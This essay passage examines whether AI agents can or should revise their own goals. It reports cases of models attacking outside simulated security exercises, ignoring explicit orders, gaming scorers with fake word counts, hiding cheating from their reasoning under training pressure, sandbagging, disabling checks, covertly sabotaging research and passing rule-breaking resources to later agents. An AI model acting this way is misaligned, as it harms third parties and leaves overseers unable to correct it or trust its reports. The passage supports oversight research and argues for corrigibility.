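If an agent assesses each risky action before taking it, the work it has already done can still bias the assessment. As Mythos 5 worked on the task, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, without new evidence for it. A self-critique late in the task would have had the same bias. A scaffold could instead show a copy of the model the evidence but not the work, ask whether the action would do harm, and block the action if the answer is yes. The check would then no longer depend on the agent acting on its own judgement.

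### Similar conduct for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to see whether the incident was a one-off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for not attempting |
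|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

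Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 may have different standards despite having the same score. If GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it couldn't see a way to succeed, a more capable model with the same standards might attack. Counting attacks would not have revealed this difference, and reading the models' reasoning reveals it only if the reasoning is accurate.

The newer Anthropic models look much better than Mythos 5, but they were also far more likely to raise the possibility that their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from changed standards and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were made up, so it might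 behave differently on a real network.

### Whether training the account changes the conduct

If a model's account can be accurate while its conduct is bad, one response is to make the account as reliable as possible and use it as a warning. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model, after answering, is prompted for a second output called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

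During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can report the cheating and keep that reward. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this arrangement to a tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

They also explain why an honest confession should earn more reward than a denial, even if the scoring model is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the scorer with a fake solution. Cheating then earns more reward for the answer. In the confession, a denial might also fool the scorer half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and a specific admission is easy for the scorer to check. If honest confessions pass more than half the time, they earn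 more reward than denials.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed was higher, because the 4.4 per cent is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. For example, if a model broke instructions in 200 of 1,000 cases and failed to confess in 44 of them, it would have failed to confess 22 per cent of its violations.

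In one experiment, a model's account of its own conduct became more accurate while the conduct got worse. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a chef's letter alternating between 12 and 18. A weaker model that counted badly scored the texts. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which raised its score even as its true accuracy fell. The same weak scorer judged the model's confessions about whether it had followed the rule, yet these became more accurate, until the model confessed nearly every time it had broken the rule.

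This is consistent with the method's design, because OpenAI made the two rewards independent. It writes that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." People then decide how to respond. METR recommends that when a monitor catches a model exploiting a flaw in the scoring, developers should fix the flaw instead of punishing the model. Developers could use confessions to find such flaws. The developer and the model would then together form the system that corrects its own standard.

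Confessions are also weakest where an agent's goals are in question. Most of the violations they missed came from confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A model that has wrongly concluded that its target is simulated might honestly report that it has nothing to confess.

In later work, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Trained models were generally more likely to admit a violation, but they seemed to do worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model learned that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't explicitly state that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Someone looking for a changed goal needs to know that reason.

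In a confession, a model lists its instructions but does not question them either. Barak and colleagues concede that a model may answer honestly about the problems its developers ask about without revealing problems they never thought of. They see the model's written reasoning as a useful second source, because nobody has trained that reasoning to fit a set form.

### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

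Written reasoning is useful in this way only if training doesn't teach the model to hide things in it. METR warned in 2025 that punishing models for detected cheating might lead them to cheat less visibly, and at worst to leave the cheating out of their reasoning.

Google later found signs of this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the training run, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest actual cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

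If there are 100 shortcuts at the start of training, about 11 go unmentioned and 89 are discussed. A 26 per cent rise brings the total to 126 at the end, of which about 46 go unmentioned and 80 are discussed. The discussed shortcuts have fallen by only about a tenth, while the unmentioned ones have quadrupled. Someone who counted only the incriminating words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

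This was a single small run, and the model was never part of a product. But in a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google does not penalize its models' reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give this run as an example of why.

In both OpenAI's and Google's results, training changed what it scored, which was the model's account and not its conduct. OpenAI rewarded an honest account and got one, while Google penalised the account and made it less informative. Conduct did not improve in either case, so a developer who wants different conduct has to find a way to score it.

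### Asking a model to correct itself morally

Self-critique can also address a model's values directly. In moral self-correction, someone asks the model to make an answer less harmful or biased, without pointing out what is wrong with it. This often improves the answer, but *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the improvement levels off over repeated rounds. It attributes this to the instruction, which activates moral concepts inside the model and makes its answers less uncertain until they settle.

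A stable answer is useful, but stability doesn't show that the answer is right or that any change in the model lasts after the instruction to self-correct is removed. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) argued that the instruction helps a model find a shortcut to a more acceptable answer without removing the underlying bias from its internal states.

In this report's terms, moral self-correction without further training is a patch. The model already had the moral concepts, and the instruction made it apply them to one answer. Constitutional AI made such patches last by training on the revised answers, but people chose the principles. Neither method has the model find fault with a standard it was using and replace it.

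### Goals that shift without a decision

Standards can still change when nobody is trying to change them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. It found problems in agents that changed their models, memories, tools or workflows, even with leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. For example, agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of past tasks, although those memories were not meant to affect safety.

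One of its examples is a customer service agent that remembers which of its past actions earned good ratings. Refunds tend to please customers, so the agent starts offering them to people who haven't asked. Each memory may be accurate, but the ratings measure satisfaction, and the company also cares whether a refund is due.

Whether this agent has revised its goal depends on what its goal was, as with the coding agent that raised its own time limit. If it was already pursuing high ratings, refunds are a new strategy. If it once gave weight to the refund policy and no longer does, its goal has shifted. An experimenter could tell it that a certain group of customers can't leave ratings and see whether it still gives them refunds they aren't owed. Whether its goal has changed or only its strategy, the agent hasn't questioned the policy. It has turned results into routines without asking what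 the results measured, as Levitt and March describe in organizations.

Wiping an agent's memory should undo this kind of drift if all the memory is in the scaffold. In the Institute's July test, some of it was online. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. Each had started afresh, but could still treat an earlier agent's departure from the rules as an ordinary resource.

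### Whether agents should revise their goals

The case for letting agents question their goals is that people often set the wrong ones. Argyris and Schön made this case for organizations, which can do more harm by pursuing a bad goal effectively than by pursuing it poorly. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar point about machines. People can't write down everything they care about, so a machine that pursues a fixed objective will sacrifice whatever they left out, and it will do more damage the more capable it is.

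In some runs of the Institute's test, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. Two of its standards then conflicted, because it was supposed to succeed and also to stay within the test. An agent that could only look for new strategies would keep searching for a way to succeed, while one that questioned the task might have concluded, correctly, that something was wrong with it. But the error can't fully explain the agent's behaviour, because the agent sometimes acted the same way when it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

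Those who oppose letting agents revise their own goals worry more about losing the ability to correct them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argued in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to resist any change to it, since it is less likely to reach a goal it no longer has. Developers make mistakes, so they need agents that accept correction anyway. The argument applies equally to a goal the agent has chosen for itself, which it has a reason to protect from people who might object.

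The Model Spec, OpenAI's published principles for its models, allows a model to pursue only the goals that follow from its instructions and from the Model Spec itself. The model may not adopt other goals as ends in themselves.

Mythos 5's reasoning is some of the best evidence for caution about letting an agent revise its own standards. The invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified all favoured finishing the task, and the model was only deciding whether a limit applied, a much smaller matter than whether the limit was a good one. If it could revise its standards by the same kind of reasoning, the revisions would probably favour finishing the task too. The results might still look like progress, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent disabled a check and got a perfect score.

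Agents with principled objections can cause trouble too. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that models covertly sabotaged AI research they objected to. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. Even if a reader would share the model's objection, researchers who don't know about the sabotage will draw false conclusions from their results, and they can't answer the objection or agree with it.

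A third position separates questioning a goal from changing it. Russell's remedy, for example, is to make machines uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic similarly invites Claude to question and challenge anything in the document. Claude may object openly or decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but Anthropic asks it not to use deception or sabotage to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it. Anthropic accepts that this may sometimes keep Claude from acting when acting would be right.

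The coding agent did this when it asked what the two-second limit was for. The developer didn't know that exact totals couldn't meet the limit, and the agent didn't know that nobody was waiting for them, so neither could have corrected the standard as well alone.

But this arrangement works only if the agent notices the conflict, reports it accurately, and then abides by the answer. Mythos 5 often failed to notice the conflict, since many of its attacks went ahead without any reasoning about harm. In three of the 25 runs with an explicit order not to attack, it attacked anyway. Anthropic's constitution describes how its models ought to behave, and these runs show that a developer's espoused theory can also differ from what its models do.

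Nobody was available to answer questions during the July exercise, so an agent that stopped to report a faulty prompt would have failed the run. If a failed run gets no reward in training, and inventing a reason to continue sometimes leads to success, training will favour inventing one. Developers who want agents to question a task would have to reward a well-founded objection at least as much as a dubious success.

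How much freedom to give an agent depends partly on how well it judges standards. To measure this, an experimenter could give it some tasks with sound requirements and others with requirements that defeat their own purpose. In half of each group, the requirement would make the task harder to finish. An agent with good judgement would question the faulty requirements whether or not they made the task harder. An agent that questioned only the inconvenient requirements would be reasoning as Mythos 5 did about the maintainer, and its objections would depend more on the difficulty of the task than on the quality of the standard.
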